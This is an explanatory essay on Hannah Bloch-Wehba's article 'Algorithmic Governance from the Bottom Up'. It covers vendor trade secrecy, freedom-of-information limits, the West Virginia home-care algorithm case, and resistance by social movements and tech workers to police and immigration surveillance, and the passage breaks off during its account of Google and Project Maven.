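# Hannah Bloch-Wehba's "Algorithmic Governance from the Bottom Up"

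## What problem does the article start from?

Algorithmic governance is the use of automated systems by public bodies to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as how much home care a disabled person receives or whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Private firms, called vendors here, sell or license many of these systems. In *Algorithmic Governance from the Bottom Up* (2022), an article in the BYU Law Review, the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba asks who can set limits on these systems. She looks mainly to social and labor movements, whereas most legal writing on the subject looks to experts, agencies and the firms themselves.

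Hannah Bloch-Wehba teaches at Texas A&M University School of Law, according to her CV page there as of June 2026. Brooklyn Law School also lists her as a visiting professor. Before entering academia, she worked as a lawyer for press freedom and open government, and she represented the news organization ProPublica in litigation over software that interprets DNA evidence. Her earlier scholarship grew out of the same concern, the public's right to see how government makes decisions.

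### How a vendor's software comes to decide

Government agencies usually buy software because they want to save money or make their decisions look more objective, and they lack the resources to write their own. In *Access to Algorithms* (2020), Bloch-Wehba describes how the purchase tends to come with a license or memorandum of understanding in which the vendor claims the contents of the system as a trade secret. The agency then acts on results that its own staff may be unable to check. When the Houston school district hired the company SAS to rate teachers by their students' test scores, the district had no access to the algorithm.

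Arrangements like this are common. One study she cites counted 157 uses of AI in federal agencies, nearly half of them bought from vendors or developed with private companies. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that 96 percent of state agencies running Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, used vendors for administrative work. These figures show how widely government agencies relied on the private sector, but not how many of the systems involved decide anything about a person's rights.

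*Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay Bloch-Wehba published with the Knight Institute in 2021, uses benefit programs in three states, including Indiana and Michigan, to show what can go wrong. Indiana privatized and automated its welfare applications in 2007. More than a million applications were then denied, many of them wrongly. The state eventually ended its contract with IBM, and the two went to court. By August 2017 Indiana had been awarded $78 million for breach of contract, and IBM planned to appeal. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had outside technology companies automate its benefit applications in 2013. The system malfunctioned, and tens of thousands of people faced false charges of fraud. Many of them had to pay civil penalties or had their wages garnished. Bloch-Wehba describes both cases in a few lines, and the totals alone don't show whether the harm came from bad software,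 a bad contract or a wish to spend less.

The workings of West Virginia's program are easier to follow because Bloch-Wehba had already gone through the court papers for *Access to Algorithms*. The state paid for home care for people with severe intellectual and developmental disabilities so that they could stay out of institutions. Each year a private company, APS Healthcare, assessed every recipient through interviews and standard questionnaires, then ran the answers through a proprietary algorithm that produced a budget. The company sent the recipient a letter stating the amount without explaining how it was calculated. Many budgets fell by tens of thousands of dollars from one year to the next, although the conditions of most of the people who later sued had not changed since their teens.

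One of them, Tara R., a 27-year-old woman with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability, lived with her father and her disabled stepmother. In 2014 her benefits dropped from about $130,000 to $72,000. Her family could no longer keep her at home, and she moved to an emergency care facility and then to a group home. Appeals failed. APS answered in form letters that it could not exceed the algorithm's budget, and the administrative judges who heard the cases declined to examine how that budget was calculated.

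The recipients sued in 2015. The following year a federal court found that the state had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used or how it weighted them. The court held that this violated due process and barred the state from continuing to use the algorithm. West Virginia replaced it with a set of tables based on clearly identified variables, which it promised to make public, and the court lifted its order in 2018. The court accepted the use of a formula to set a person's budget, provided the person could see the formula and dispute it.

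### Where freedom of information law stops

A lawsuit takes years and requires a willing lawyer, so freedom of information law looks like an easier way to get the same facts. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), anyone may ask an agency for its records without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. All fifty states have their own statutes, many modeled on FOIA. Source code is a kind of written record, so in principle a journalist could ask for it, but a request for a vendor's system can fail at several points.

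A FOIA request for a vendor's code may fail because the agency does not "control" the record. FOIA covers only records that an agency controls, which courts decide by weighing factors such as what the record's creator intended and how freely the agency can use and dispose of it. When an agency licenses software, it runs the program but the vendor keeps the code. In 1996 a federal court held that a legal research database the publisher West had licensed to the Justice Department was not the department's record. This gap in FOIA existed before agencies used AI. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of requests about the disaster, but requesters could not get the files held by its main shuttle contractor, a private company.

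Even if the agency controls the code, the vendor can still invoke Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. From 1974, an influential test required some showing of harm before an agency could withhold commercial information, for instance substantial damage to the firm's competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information now qualifies if the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A 2016 amendment favors disclosure, allowing an agency to withhold information only where it reasonably foresees harm from release, and the Knight Institute essay treats the breadth of the exemption as unsettled. This uncertainty tends to help the vendor, because agencies normally warn vendors when someone requests their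 confidential information, the vendor can sue to block release, and the threat of a suit alone gives the agency a reason to side with the vendor.

Governments also sometimes sign contracts promising not to treat a vendor's tool as an ordinary public record. ShotSpotter, whose sensors locate gunfire for more than ninety jurisdictions, sent a nationwide memo urging cities not to disclose its data, and some cities agreed that their contracts with the company exempted the data from public records law. Police agencies have also cited nondisclosure agreements when refusing to release audits and test results. Since the 2019 decision, a promise of secrecy has protected vendors more, because the promise itself helps bring the information within Exemption 4.

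Bloch-Wehba knew nearly all of this when she finished *Access to Algorithms* in February 2020, but she was still hopeful. On control, she pointed out that courts had called it decisive whether the agency had used, read or relied on the record. An agency that cuts someone's care because of a program's output has surely relied on the program. She read Exemption 4 as covering things like sales statistics and customer lists that firms give regulators, and saw little sign that Congress meant it to cover the government's own method of deciding about constitutional rights. She also found support in the First Amendment, under which courts recognize a public right to attend bail and sentencing hearings. She argued that if software helps set bail, the public's right should extend to how it does so.

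Bloch-Wehba was most interested in who could bring the claim. A newspaper can file a records request, so the burden of forcing disclosure of a secret method need not fall on someone who has just lost her home care.

Bloch-Wehba conceded that hardly anyone had tried these arguments on proprietary decision tools. A year later her tone had changed, and her Knight Institute essay described public records laws as proving of limited use to people trying to understand government AI. The essay did record a success, a 2020 appeals court ruling that opened up a computer model the Environmental Protection Agency had used in setting greenhouse gas policy. But the agency's defense rested on a privilege for internal deliberation, so the case is little guide to what happens when a vendor claims trade secrecy. She still called disclosure a precondition of accountability, and credited records requests with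 exposing the dealings between police departments and their suppliers.

### The technocratic remedies and her objection

Scholars and companies had been working on other ways to make algorithms accountable, partly because disclosure had proved disappointing. Bloch-Wehba calls this approach technocratic, meaning that experts, agencies and firms do most of the oversight.

The remedy closest to the West Virginia case is to give the affected person an explanation. Tara R.'s family needed to know why the budget had fallen, and a vendor can often explain that without publishing its code, which makes the remedy fair to both sides. But Bloch-Wehba objects that the person who receives the explanation may be unable to share it. Litigants often accept a protective order that lets them see the vendor's methods but not disclose them. In Houston, where the teachers' union sued over the ratings, SAS let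 the union's expert inspect its code on such terms. The expert concluded that teachers could not meaningfully verify their scores. When the union mentioned his report in a blog post that contained no trade secrets, SAS asked the court to hold the plaintiffs in contempt. The court refused, but the episode suggests that a vendor may expect people to keep quiet about more than its trade secrets in return for an explanation.

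In *Accountable Algorithms*, a much-cited 2017 article, Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing source code does little good because most people cannot read it. They proposed verification instead, in which the developer would justify the system's features by the policy they serve and demonstrate that the system followed its stated rules. This could catch arbitrary treatment without revealing trade secrets. But it leaves a great deal to the developer, since people learn that the system followed the rules without having any part in choosing them.

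Audits can reveal patterns that an explanation of a single decision would not. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested face recognition software and found more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, a pattern that a single misidentified person could not have seen. The law professors David Engstrom and Daniel Ho propose that agencies keep testing software after they adopt it, by giving people a random sample of the cases it has decided and comparing the results. Bloch-Wehba likes the idea, especially if agencies publish the results for comment. But she doubts that an agency convinced that its software brings savings will look hard for evidence that it doesn't, or that a poorly funded local office could manage the work.

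Impact assessments require an agency to study a system's likely effects, sometimes with public comment, while it can still change its mind. Bloch-Wehba considers them an improvement over company assurances, but cautions that trade secrecy may leave assessors with little to examine. She is most critical of vendors' ethics commitments. They have some merit, since the firm that builds a system knows it best and can fix it without waiting for a legislature. But many of the promises are too vague to hold anyone to, and while technology companies were making them, the industry was successfully lobbying for trade agreements that shield source code from disclosure.

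Her central objection applies even where these remedies work well. A government could explain its system, audit it and correct its errors without giving the public any say in whether to use it. In the Knight Institute essay, she writes that people subject to algorithmic policing "want the decision not to take place at all." Someone who objects to the police scanning faces, for example, would still object if the face recognition system were accurate.

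Bloch-Wehba makes this argument about policing, where it is strongest, but it fits public benefits less well. The West Virginia plaintiffs wanted their care paid for, and a published formula that they could dispute addressed much of their complaint. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to impact assessments with real public comment, if the comments can stop a purchase.

Bloch-Wehba uses New York City as an example of a remedy that stalled before anyone could ask the larger question. In 2017 the city created a task force to recommend how its government should use automated decision systems. The law called for a process that would let the public "meaningfully assess" how each agency's system functions and how the city uses it. *Access to Algorithms* presents this as a model because the city would publish information without waiting for a request. By the time of her Knight Institute essay,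 Bloch-Wehba was reporting that the city would not tell the task force which systems it was using. She introduces the case as one where compiling a full list proved too difficult, which is not quite the same as a refusal. More staff could solve the first problem, but a refusal would call for a legal order. Either way, the task force had to advise on software it could not identify. This is good evidence against panels with no power to demand documents, but weaker evidence against expert oversight in general.

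### The thesis of the 2022 article

The 2022 article examines how social movements' demands complicate the legal picture, a question that a footnote in *Access to Algorithms* had deferred. Bloch-Wehba begins with AI's promise to make government more efficient, accurate and fair. In practice, she argues, automation arrives through collaborations between public bodies and firms that increase the power of both, widen existing gaps in transparency and accountability, and obstruct people seeking justice. Proposals in the young body of law on the subject have been technocratic.

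So far, the article follows Bloch-Wehba's earlier work. Her 2021 essay had already called for direct participation and community control, and had sought them largely through contract terms and disclosure rules. In the 2022 article, she looks instead to social and labor movements for restraint. She argues that these movements share the worries behind the technocratic proposals, but that they resist directly and confront the ties between economic power, racial hierarchy and government surveillance. Her concern now includes employees of technology companies as well as the people on whom governments use the software. In three case studies, she follows tech workers and social movements opposing technologies that, in her account, extend surveillance and move wealth to the private sector. Because state and private power are so intertwined, the movements have had to work both inside and outside firms.

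Bloch-Wehba therefore argues that the dominant ways of regulating government technology still privilege private firms and elite institutions and sideline the movements' demands. For her, the fundamental challenge the movements pose is whether and how law and policy can accommodate demands for control from below. In response, she sketches a form of algorithmic accountability in which workers and the public have a larger part in determining how firms and government institutions work together.

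## How do workers and movements resist in her three case studies?

In the abstract of her 2022 article, Bloch-Wehba doesn't name the technologies or firms in her three case studies. One possible reason movements may have to work both inside and outside firms is that a partial win can be undone. If a city drops a product, the vendor can sell it to another city, and if the vendor withdraws, the city can look for another supplier. Her 2021 essay for the Knight Institute discusses three examples from policing that test this reasoning: facial recognition in general, Amazon's Ring doorbells and the face-search company Clearview AI.

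### Facial recognition, Clearview AI and Ring

Facial recognition software picks out the distinctive features of a face and compares them with a database of photographs. According to the essay, most states were using the technology in their motor vehicle departments, and 26 let police search driver's license photos for suspects. A search could therefore include people who had never been arrested.

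Much of the advocacy against facial recognition targeted the private companies involved, and some vendors responded by announcing a moratorium on sales to police. Opponents of police technology also had successes with local government. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* describes how the Los Angeles police gave up PredPol, a program that predicted where property crimes would happen, in spring 2020 after years of local resistance. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June. In January 2021, Oakland's city council voted unanimously to ban both predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which includes facial recognition.

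A company's moratorium binds only that company, while a city's ban on a technology applies to every vendor, but only in that city. So persuading the city council probably achieves more locally than persuading one company when the police buy the software themselves.

Clearview AI shows how little a moratorium by other companies may achieve. Its software compares a person's photo with images copied from sites such as Facebook and Twitter. In early 2020 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using it, often without telling the public. Clearview later said it would stop supplying private businesses, but it kept its police customers. It may since have become more important to federal immigration enforcement. The Left Hook's *The Digital Dragnet Has Expanded in the Workplace and in Immigration Enforcement*, a secondhand account citing investigations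 by The Guardian, Wired and NPR, lists Clearview among the vendors on which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) increasingly relies.

Clearview, however, is a weak example of resistance. Bloch-Wehba writes only that advocates have "likely grown concerned" about the company, and she describes no campaign against it. The case better illustrates an obstacle to starting one, which is that residents can't ask their council to ban a tool they have never heard of. The records requests that exposed such dealings were, in her account, part of a larger effort by activists to shrink policing and build community-led alternatives.

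Vendors may stay hidden even when a law requires disclosure. New York City passed such a law for police surveillance technology in 2020, and the police department began publishing its policies for comment. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained that the police had still "refused to disclose surveillance vendors and tools," according to The Nation's *Defund the Police Algorithms*. The department did not respond directly to the criticism and pointed the magazine to its published policies.

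Of the three examples, Ring best supports her argument, because the police don't have to buy anything. Amazon sells the cameras to residents, who can see, talk to and record whoever comes to the door. The cameras connect to an app called Neighbors, which had more than 10 million users in 2020 by Amazon's count (Brayne, Lageson and Levy, *Surveillance Deputies*, 2023). When Bloch-Wehba wrote her essay, Amazon also had partnerships with hundreds of law enforcement agencies, which gave them access to footage and encouraged more people to get the cameras.

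The partnerships bring Amazon customers and give the police access to a camera network that residents have paid for. A city council could end its police department's partnership, but the cameras would stay on people's doors, and officers could still ask the owners for recordings. The council would also have little say in what Amazon added to the product. The company was reportedly considering facial recognition at the time, and anyone who wanted to stop that had to put pressure on Amazon.

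### Pressure from inside the firm

The pressure in these examples comes from outside the companies. Bloch-Wehba says that workers also resist in her case studies, but the essay doesn't describe employees organizing against any of the three technologies. Recent campaigns over immigration enforcement illustrate worker resistance better.

Some Google employees have organized as Googlers Against ICE. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts*, a member called Alex says the group has four demands. The first two are that the company acknowledge the danger and violence workers face and that it hold a question-and-answer session for them. These requests are small compared with canceling a contract, but employees can't easily oppose what their company has sold if they don't know what it is.

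Other groups ask for more. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, organized workers call on the heads of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and to tell employees about contracts with ICE and other homeland security agencies. They also want Congress to ban the use of AI for violence and mass surveillance. They write that they are "taking matters into our own hands" in the absence of federal oversight. The statement addresses both the state and the firms, an approach that Bloch-Wehba's argument would support.

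Google workers and a woman detained in an ICE raid have rejected the defense that elected governments make policy and companies merely supply tools. Hashmi (2025) quotes the woman, Maria Domingo Garcia, a mother of four. The raid, on food processing plants in Mississippi, led to nearly 700 arrests. She had learned that Palantir's technology helped make the raid possible, and she was angry to hear the data company's chief executive, Alex Karp, argue that firms like his are not responsible for making policy. The Google workers, who objected to their employer's security work, didn't think the company "got a pass" for coding an algorithm instead of pulling a trigger, as The Nation put it.

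Karp's argument has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not a company or its staff, so a firm that chooses among lawful policies is also exercising power that nobody gave it. But the argument applies better to a vendor that waits for orders than to one that promotes its products to agencies, as Amazon did when it marketed facial recognition to the police.

Employees who object also take risks. According to Abdalla, in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, companies have increased retaliation against worker activists and begun to write contracts that prevent cancellation under worker pressure. A firm can then cite its government contract as a legal reason to refuse its employees' demands, and even executives who agreed with them would have to break the contract to act. Bloch-Wehba (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, adds that the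 law often allows firms to retaliate against internal critics, leakers and organizers, although lawmakers and the public depend on leaks for much of what they know about the industry.

The number of firms involved is also growing. In January 2026, as tech workers pressed their employers over ties to ICE, Tech Brew (2026) reported that the agency was looking to buy data and advertising tools built to target consumers. Employees at an advertising company may never have thought of their work as surveillance, and they would have to find out about a sale before they could object to it.

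DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein's 2024 taxonomy sorts people's responses to algorithmic harm into protecting oneself, pressuring those in control and strengthening capacity. City bans and worker petitions are forms of pressure. Records requests and the Google workers' question-and-answer session would count as strengthening capacity, since they prepare people for later campaigns. Self-protection hardly appears in any of these campaigns because it would do little. A person who declines to buy a Ring camera still has to walk past the neighbors' cameras, and deleting a social media account doesn't remove photos that Clearview has already copied.

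### Ending a system or making it fairer

Bloch-Wehba's abstract doesn't explain how economic power, racial hierarchy and government surveillance are connected, but the lawyer Melodi Dinçer describes one link in *Data Justice Readiness*. Dinçer writes that governments cut social services, which left gaps that technology companies saw as a market. The companies sold agencies tools to classify and manage people who were struggling, from predictive policing to automated benefits systems. These tools most harm communities that the police already watch closely and public services neglect, so they deepen racial inequality as well as poverty. The fees paid to vendors could have funded services in those communities.

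If that account is right, making a system more accurate could even add to the harm. Facial recognition performs worst on darker-skinned women, and a vendor that evened out the error rates would satisfy people who object to biased software. But the vendor might then sell to more police departments, which could end up searching more Black people's faces than before.

Steven Renderos, who directs the advocacy group MediaJustice, objects to Clearview because its searchable database of faces may frighten people away from protests, where they go to be politically visible. His objection isn't about error rates, since more accurate matching would make this problem worse. MediaJustice's *Defund the Police Algorithms*, an excerpt from the Nation article, describes his campaigns against Amazon and Palantir as an attempt to replace a technical debate with an "abolitionist" one about whether such technology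 should have any role in policing vulnerable communities.

Some scholars think police technology could reduce racial injustice. The Knight Institute essay cites Bennett Capers, who suggests that broad surveillance might reduce racial profiling, and Andrew Ferguson, who argues that data from predictive policing could help hold officers to account. Bloch-Wehba replies that this depends on the tools themselves being unbiased. That is a fair condition, but it is an argument about accuracy and fairness, and abolitionists want to move beyond those terms. A consistent abolitionist would have to explain why even an unbiased tool that reduced profiling should be abolished, and Renderos's point about protest is one possible answer.

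The same evidence can support demands to repair a system or to remove it. In *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people from community organizations, universities and the public sector about an algorithm that forecasts where and when crime will occur in Chicago. The groups disagreed about what the algorithm's bias was a symptom of, and they used evidence of that bias strategically to support different ends. A finding of bias may therefore unite people in a campaign without settling which of the two demands they support.

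## What would the law have to change?

Bloch-Wehba ends the abstract of the 2022 article by asking for "a more vibrant role" for workers and the public in the dealings between government and firms. The abstract doesn't name a statute to pass or a body that would hold the new power. It also doesn't address what should happen when workers and the public disagree, for instance if a town wants a system that the vendor's engineers refuse to build.

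The abstract also doesn't make fully clear whether the movements should add to expert oversight, correct it or replace it. Bloch-Wehba calls their vision an "alternative" to that of technocrats and firms, which sounds like replacement. But in her 2021 essay for the Knight Institute, she calls technical methods of accountability essential, though no substitute for public disclosure, and she wants the public to determine whether governments use AI systems at all. She most likely means that experts would keep testing and auditing the systems, while the public decided whether governments should use them. Cotter (2024), in *Epistemic-Democratic Tension in the Bottom-Up Governance of Algorithms*, takes a similar view of online platforms, calling top-down governance "essential yet insufficient." Cotter also points to a tension between including many people in a decision and relying on expertise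 to make it.

The 2021 essay has concrete proposals for public control, most of them aimed at the period before a government signs a contract.

### A public say before the purchase

Local surveillance oversight laws require police departments to get the elected legislature's approval before they acquire a new kind of camera or tracking software. By the time of the essay, Nashville, Seattle and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had passed laws requiring this approval and the publication of impact assessments and use policies. The American Civil Liberties Union had drafted a model bill for other places to copy. These laws let legislators veto a purchase and give residents a chance to lobby them before the money is spent.

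Of the laws Bloch-Wehba describes, those that let a council refuse surveillance technology come closest to the power she wants the public to have, since the council can reject even a system that works perfectly. But police agencies have sometimes fought these laws. The laws also apply only to surveillance, so a formula like the one that cut home care in West Virginia would probably never come before a council. A law about acquisitions may also not cover arrangements like Amazon's Ring partnerships, in which residents bought the cameras. New York City's 2020 law lets the public comment later, because the police publish policies for comment on technologies they already use.

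Washington State passed a statute in 2020 that covers only facial recognition. A government agency may not "develop, procure or use" the technology until it has prepared a detailed accountability report. Before finalizing the report, the agency must open it to public review and comment and hold at least three community meetings. Bloch-Wehba singles the law out as a victory because people can raise problems of bias, accuracy and trade secrecy while the agency can still choose whether to adopt the technology.

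In Bloch-Wehba's account, however, the public can comment on a purchase but cannot block it. An agency could hold three meetings where people object, record the objections and still buy the software. Bloch-Wehba worries, as she does about impact assessments generally, that trade secrecy may leave little in the report worth discussing. She adds that vendors may end up shaping the process meant to expose them.

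Bloch-Wehba would extend the idea beyond surveillance by having cities and states ask for public input each time they adopt a new algorithmic decision system. They would also disclose the systems they already run. Helsinki and Amsterdam had begun to do this with AI registers, public websites that describe certain systems in use. A register can't stop a purchase, but people need to know that a system exists before they can object to it.

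### Terms in the contract

A government can also set conditions on the software it buys. At a minimum, Bloch-Wehba wants statutes to limit agencies' ability to sign contracts that get around open records laws. She would require agencies choosing among bidders to consider both price and whether a bidder relies on trade secrecy to keep its algorithm from the public. Many states would have to amend their procurement laws to allow this. She would also have vendors publish important information about how their technology works in return for receiving public money, much as a 2013 White House directive told agencies to plan for sharing the data from research they fund.

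Some legislation already limits secrecy at a later stage. Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment tools, which score defendants, bars the tools' builders and users from invoking trade secrets to block discovery in a criminal case. The same year, Representative Mark Takano introduced a federal bill under which trade secrecy alone could not justify withholding evidence from criminal defendants. Bloch-Wehba welcomes both but thinks they don't go far enough. They help people already charged with a crime, and they don't cover license plate readers or predictive policing.

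Vendors might respond to stricter terms by refusing to bid or by investing less. Bloch-Wehba replies that many of them have little choice, because they sell mainly or only to governments. This is persuasive for a company that makes gunfire sensors for police, but less so for Amazon or Microsoft, which could do without one county's business. A state law covering every public buyer would give a small county more leverage than it has alone.

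She also concedes that most people couldn't use what vendors disclosed, but suggests that disclosure might create a "market for expertise," in which journalists and civil society groups do the analysis. This is plausible, but residents would still depend on experts to find out what a system does, though these experts would work for the public instead of the vendor.

Procurement reform would give the most direct power to purchasing officials, who may not want it or have time to use it. Potts, in *Broken Buying*, argues that competitive-bidding laws are already a central reason state and local governments struggle to get things done quickly and cheaply. An openness rule would add another requirement for officials to assess and losing bidders to dispute. Progress also seems slow. In June 2026 NASPO (2026), the association of state procurement officials, promoted an article on how states should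 buy AI for fair, transparent and accountable use. According to its summary, state and local contracts for AI "overwhelmingly lack provisions," apparently meaning provisions for such use.

Government could avoid some of these negotiations by having its own staff write the software. The title of Bloch-Wehba's 2023 paper, *A Public Technology Option*, suggests this approach, since a public option is usually a service that government provides as an alternative to private ones. The abstract starts from the state's growing reliance on private firms for complex technology. Her 2021 essay had already pointed to a federal policy that favors publicly developed code. If an agency wrote and owned its program, it would control the source code, and no vendor could claim the method as a trade secret. But agencies often buy software because they can't afford to write it. Public ownership also wouldn't give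 residents a vote, and a police department could build its own face recognition system even if they didn't want one.

### Bargaining over software at work

Labor law offers workers a different kind of power, which they exercise against their employer. A warehouse worker with an automated quota has a complaint about algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, monitor, rate or discipline workers. An engineer whose employer sells software to the police has a different complaint.

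The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main federal law on private-sector unions, requires an employer to negotiate in good faith with its workers' union about pay, hours and other working conditions. It is partly unsettled whether this duty covers systems that set quotas or schedules. Ellie Spangler, a student fellow who examined the law for the Roosevelt Institute in 2026, begins with two Supreme Court decisions. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Court held that an employer had to bargain over contracting out work that its unionized staff had been doing. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), it held that employers must bargain over some other business decisions only if the benefit to collective bargaining outweighs the burden on the business. The Court left decisions about automation for later cases.

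Employers can therefore argue that the choice of software belongs to management. Unions can answer that a right to bargain over shift times means little if they can't discuss the algorithm that sets them. According to Spangler, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, held in *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024) that workplace surveillance technology triggers a duty to bargain when it affects working conditions. No precedent settles the matter for automated systems in general, so a union probably has a stronger case over a monitoring tool than over a program that assigns work.

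The NLRA excludes employees of state and local governments, including the caseworkers and clerks who use many of the systems in algorithmic governance. State law covers their bargaining rights. Spangler proposes that California amend four public-sector labor statutes so that unions can bargain over the adoption and material modification of automated systems. She aims to protect workers, but the change might also help the public. A caseworkers' union could question benefits software before the agency installed it, and might raise errors that would hurt claimants as well as staff. But the union would have no duty to raise them, and caseworkers might welcome software that spared them tedious work even if it treated claimants badly.

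States have less freedom in the private sector. They generally may not regulate matters that Congress meant to leave to the economic contest between labor and management, but they may set minimum standards that apply whether or not a workplace has a union. California's No Robo Bosses Act would set such a standard by barring employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone and requiring a human to review the decision first. The bill had passed the state Senate and was pending in the Assembly when Spangler wrote.

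California has also adopted privacy regulations on automated decisions, and businesses must comply by January 1, 2027. Workers will have the right to be notified, to get an explanation after certain decisions and, in limited cases, to opt out. Spangler doubts that a lone worker will gain much. The employer judges for itself whether a human is involved enough to exempt a system from the rules, conducts its own risk assessment, and may withhold trade secrets. She suggests that unions pool the information workers receive. If ten thousand workers requested their information, the union could find a pattern that no single worker could see and use it in negotiations.

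### Restricting practices instead of revealing them

Workers in Europe had already tried to use disclosure in this way, and *Data Laws at Work* (Dubal, 2025) examines what they got from it. The cases arose under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law and the model for California's privacy statute. A nonprofit and a drivers' union helped eleven drivers for the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber demand their data and an explanation of how software managed them.

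Three of the drivers had lost their work with Ola and wanted to know, among other things, how the company used a "fraud probability score." The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favor, rejecting Ola's trade secrecy claim and ordering the company to explain its main criteria and their role in automated decisions. Ola disclosed that it allocated rides using factors such as a driver's cancellation history, distance from the customer and fraud score, but it did not say how much each one counted. By then, about three years after the drivers filed their claims, the rules had changed.

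Eight Uber drivers won a similar ruling on pay and the allocation of work in April 2023. When Dubal wrote, Uber had still not given them adequate information and had paid a large penalty for failing to comply.

Dubal concludes that transparency does little against systems that keep changing and that judge workers relative to one another. Leaked Amazon documents, for example, describe dismissing warehouse workers whose productivity is in the bottom 25 percent. A worker who knew this could speed up, but if everyone did the same, a quarter would still be at the bottom. Dubal therefore wants future laws to ban harmful practices in pay, evaluation and dismissal, as older workplace laws did, instead of only requiring employers to disclose them.

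The Ola case supports this argument better than the Uber case, in which the immediate problem was that the company didn't obey the court. Stronger enforcement might have solved that. Disclosure also had some value. Requests for data helped a few drivers get their jobs back, and evidence of close control by software can help drivers prove that they are employees with employment rights. Lawmakers also have to learn about a practice before they can ban it. Still, even with a union, a nonprofit and a court on their side, these drivers couldn't change how the systems set their pay or ended their work.

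Some American legislators have proposed restrictions of the kind Dubal favors. ITIF's *Stop Blaming Facial Recognition for Workplace Surveillance* (2026), which criticizes the focus on facial recognition, reports that two senators reintroduced the Stop Spying Bosses Act and the No Robot Bosses Act in June 2026. A California bill to ban workplace monitoring tools that use facial, gait or emotion recognition died that February, but a successor was already advancing.

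### Objecting to what the product does

Even a broad right to bargain over software at work might not help an engineer who objects to what her company's product does to other people. Silbermann explains in *Organizing for Morality in High Tech* that courts have limited the duty to bargain to workers' material interests in their jobs, such as pay, job security and safety, and the NLRA's protection for collective action to employees' interests "as employees." In 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win military contracts. They objected to the military work, so on Silbermann's reading Google would probably have had no duty to bargain over it, and the law would probably not have protected their refusal.

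Bloch-Wehba is somewhat more hopeful in *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* (2023). She observes that tech workers often combine complaints about their own conditions with objections to their employers' products, and reports that a growing number of workers who lost their jobs after organizing were winning claims before the labor board. The two accounts are compatible if those workers won because their own working conditions were part of the dispute. An employee who opposes a contract with immigration authorities would then be safer raising that objection in a campaign that also concerns pay or safety.

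To protect the objection by itself, the law would have to treat the morality of an employer's business as a condition of employment, an idea Silbermann explores. A company can also agree to more than the law requires. OnLabor's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* suggests that unions of office and non-office workers could together press management to adopt a 2021 framework for assessing how AI products affect low-wage workers. This would give workers a say while a product was still in development, but only if they had enough power to make management agree.

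### Protecting workers who disclose

Workers who can't bargain over a product may still be able to tell others about it. In *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, Bloch-Wehba argues that regulating the technology industry requires broader protection for whistleblowers, because lawmakers and the public rely so heavily on leaks from its firms. She argues that this protection can't replace systematic disclosure rules.

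The United States has no general law protecting people who expose wrongdoing at work, so their protection depends on what they report. The Dodd-Frank Act protects and can reward people who report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the commission tens of thousands of pages of company documents in 2021. By contrast, Christopher Wylie broke a nondisclosure agreement to reveal how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data in political campaigns, and no statute would have protected him if the company had sued. An employee who knew that a vendor's program was wrongly cutting people's benefits might also lack protection, unless the vendor had misled its investors too.

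Bloch-Wehba's 2023 essay proposes three main changes. Legislators would write whistleblower protections into laws on platform and algorithmic transparency, so that regulators could check firms' reports against what insiders know. Congress would add such protections to the Federal Trade Commission Act, because the commission lacks the means to monitor compliance with its orders. Expert agencies might also set up hotlines for complaints about legal and ethical violations.

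These changes would give workers some security and regulators better information, usually after a firm had built or sold the product. Regulators would still decide what to do. Bloch-Wehba adds that oversight driven by leaks can make lawmakers chase the latest scandal and neglect broader problems, such as the lack of a comprehensive privacy law. The hotlines' coverage of ethical complaints matters because much of what tech workers object to is legal. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, call whistleblower programs a promising way to uncover noncompliance with AI regulations. Noncompliance would not include a lawful sale of face recognition software to a police department, however strongly the people who wrote the software oppose the sale.

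## Does pressure from below work, and whom does it represent?

Employees can press their employer to give up a sale even when it is lawful. Google employees did this in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze military data. They persuaded Google to withdraw, but the program continued without the company, which makes Maven a good test of what such pressure can change.

### Project Maven with and without Google

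The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts get through drone footage, according to Pigman (2026) in *AI at war*. Google had a $9 million contract to build image-recognition software for it. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) write that many people saw the contract as a trial run for one worth $10 billion.

Details of the work leaked in March 2018. Within weeks more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen engineers resigned. The nine engineers who refused to build a security feature for military work added to the pressure. Google could probably have found others to build it, but it didn't want to alienate such influential staff. In June the company said it would let the contract expire. A week later it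 published principles that ruled out AI weapons and other technology whose main purpose was to injure people.

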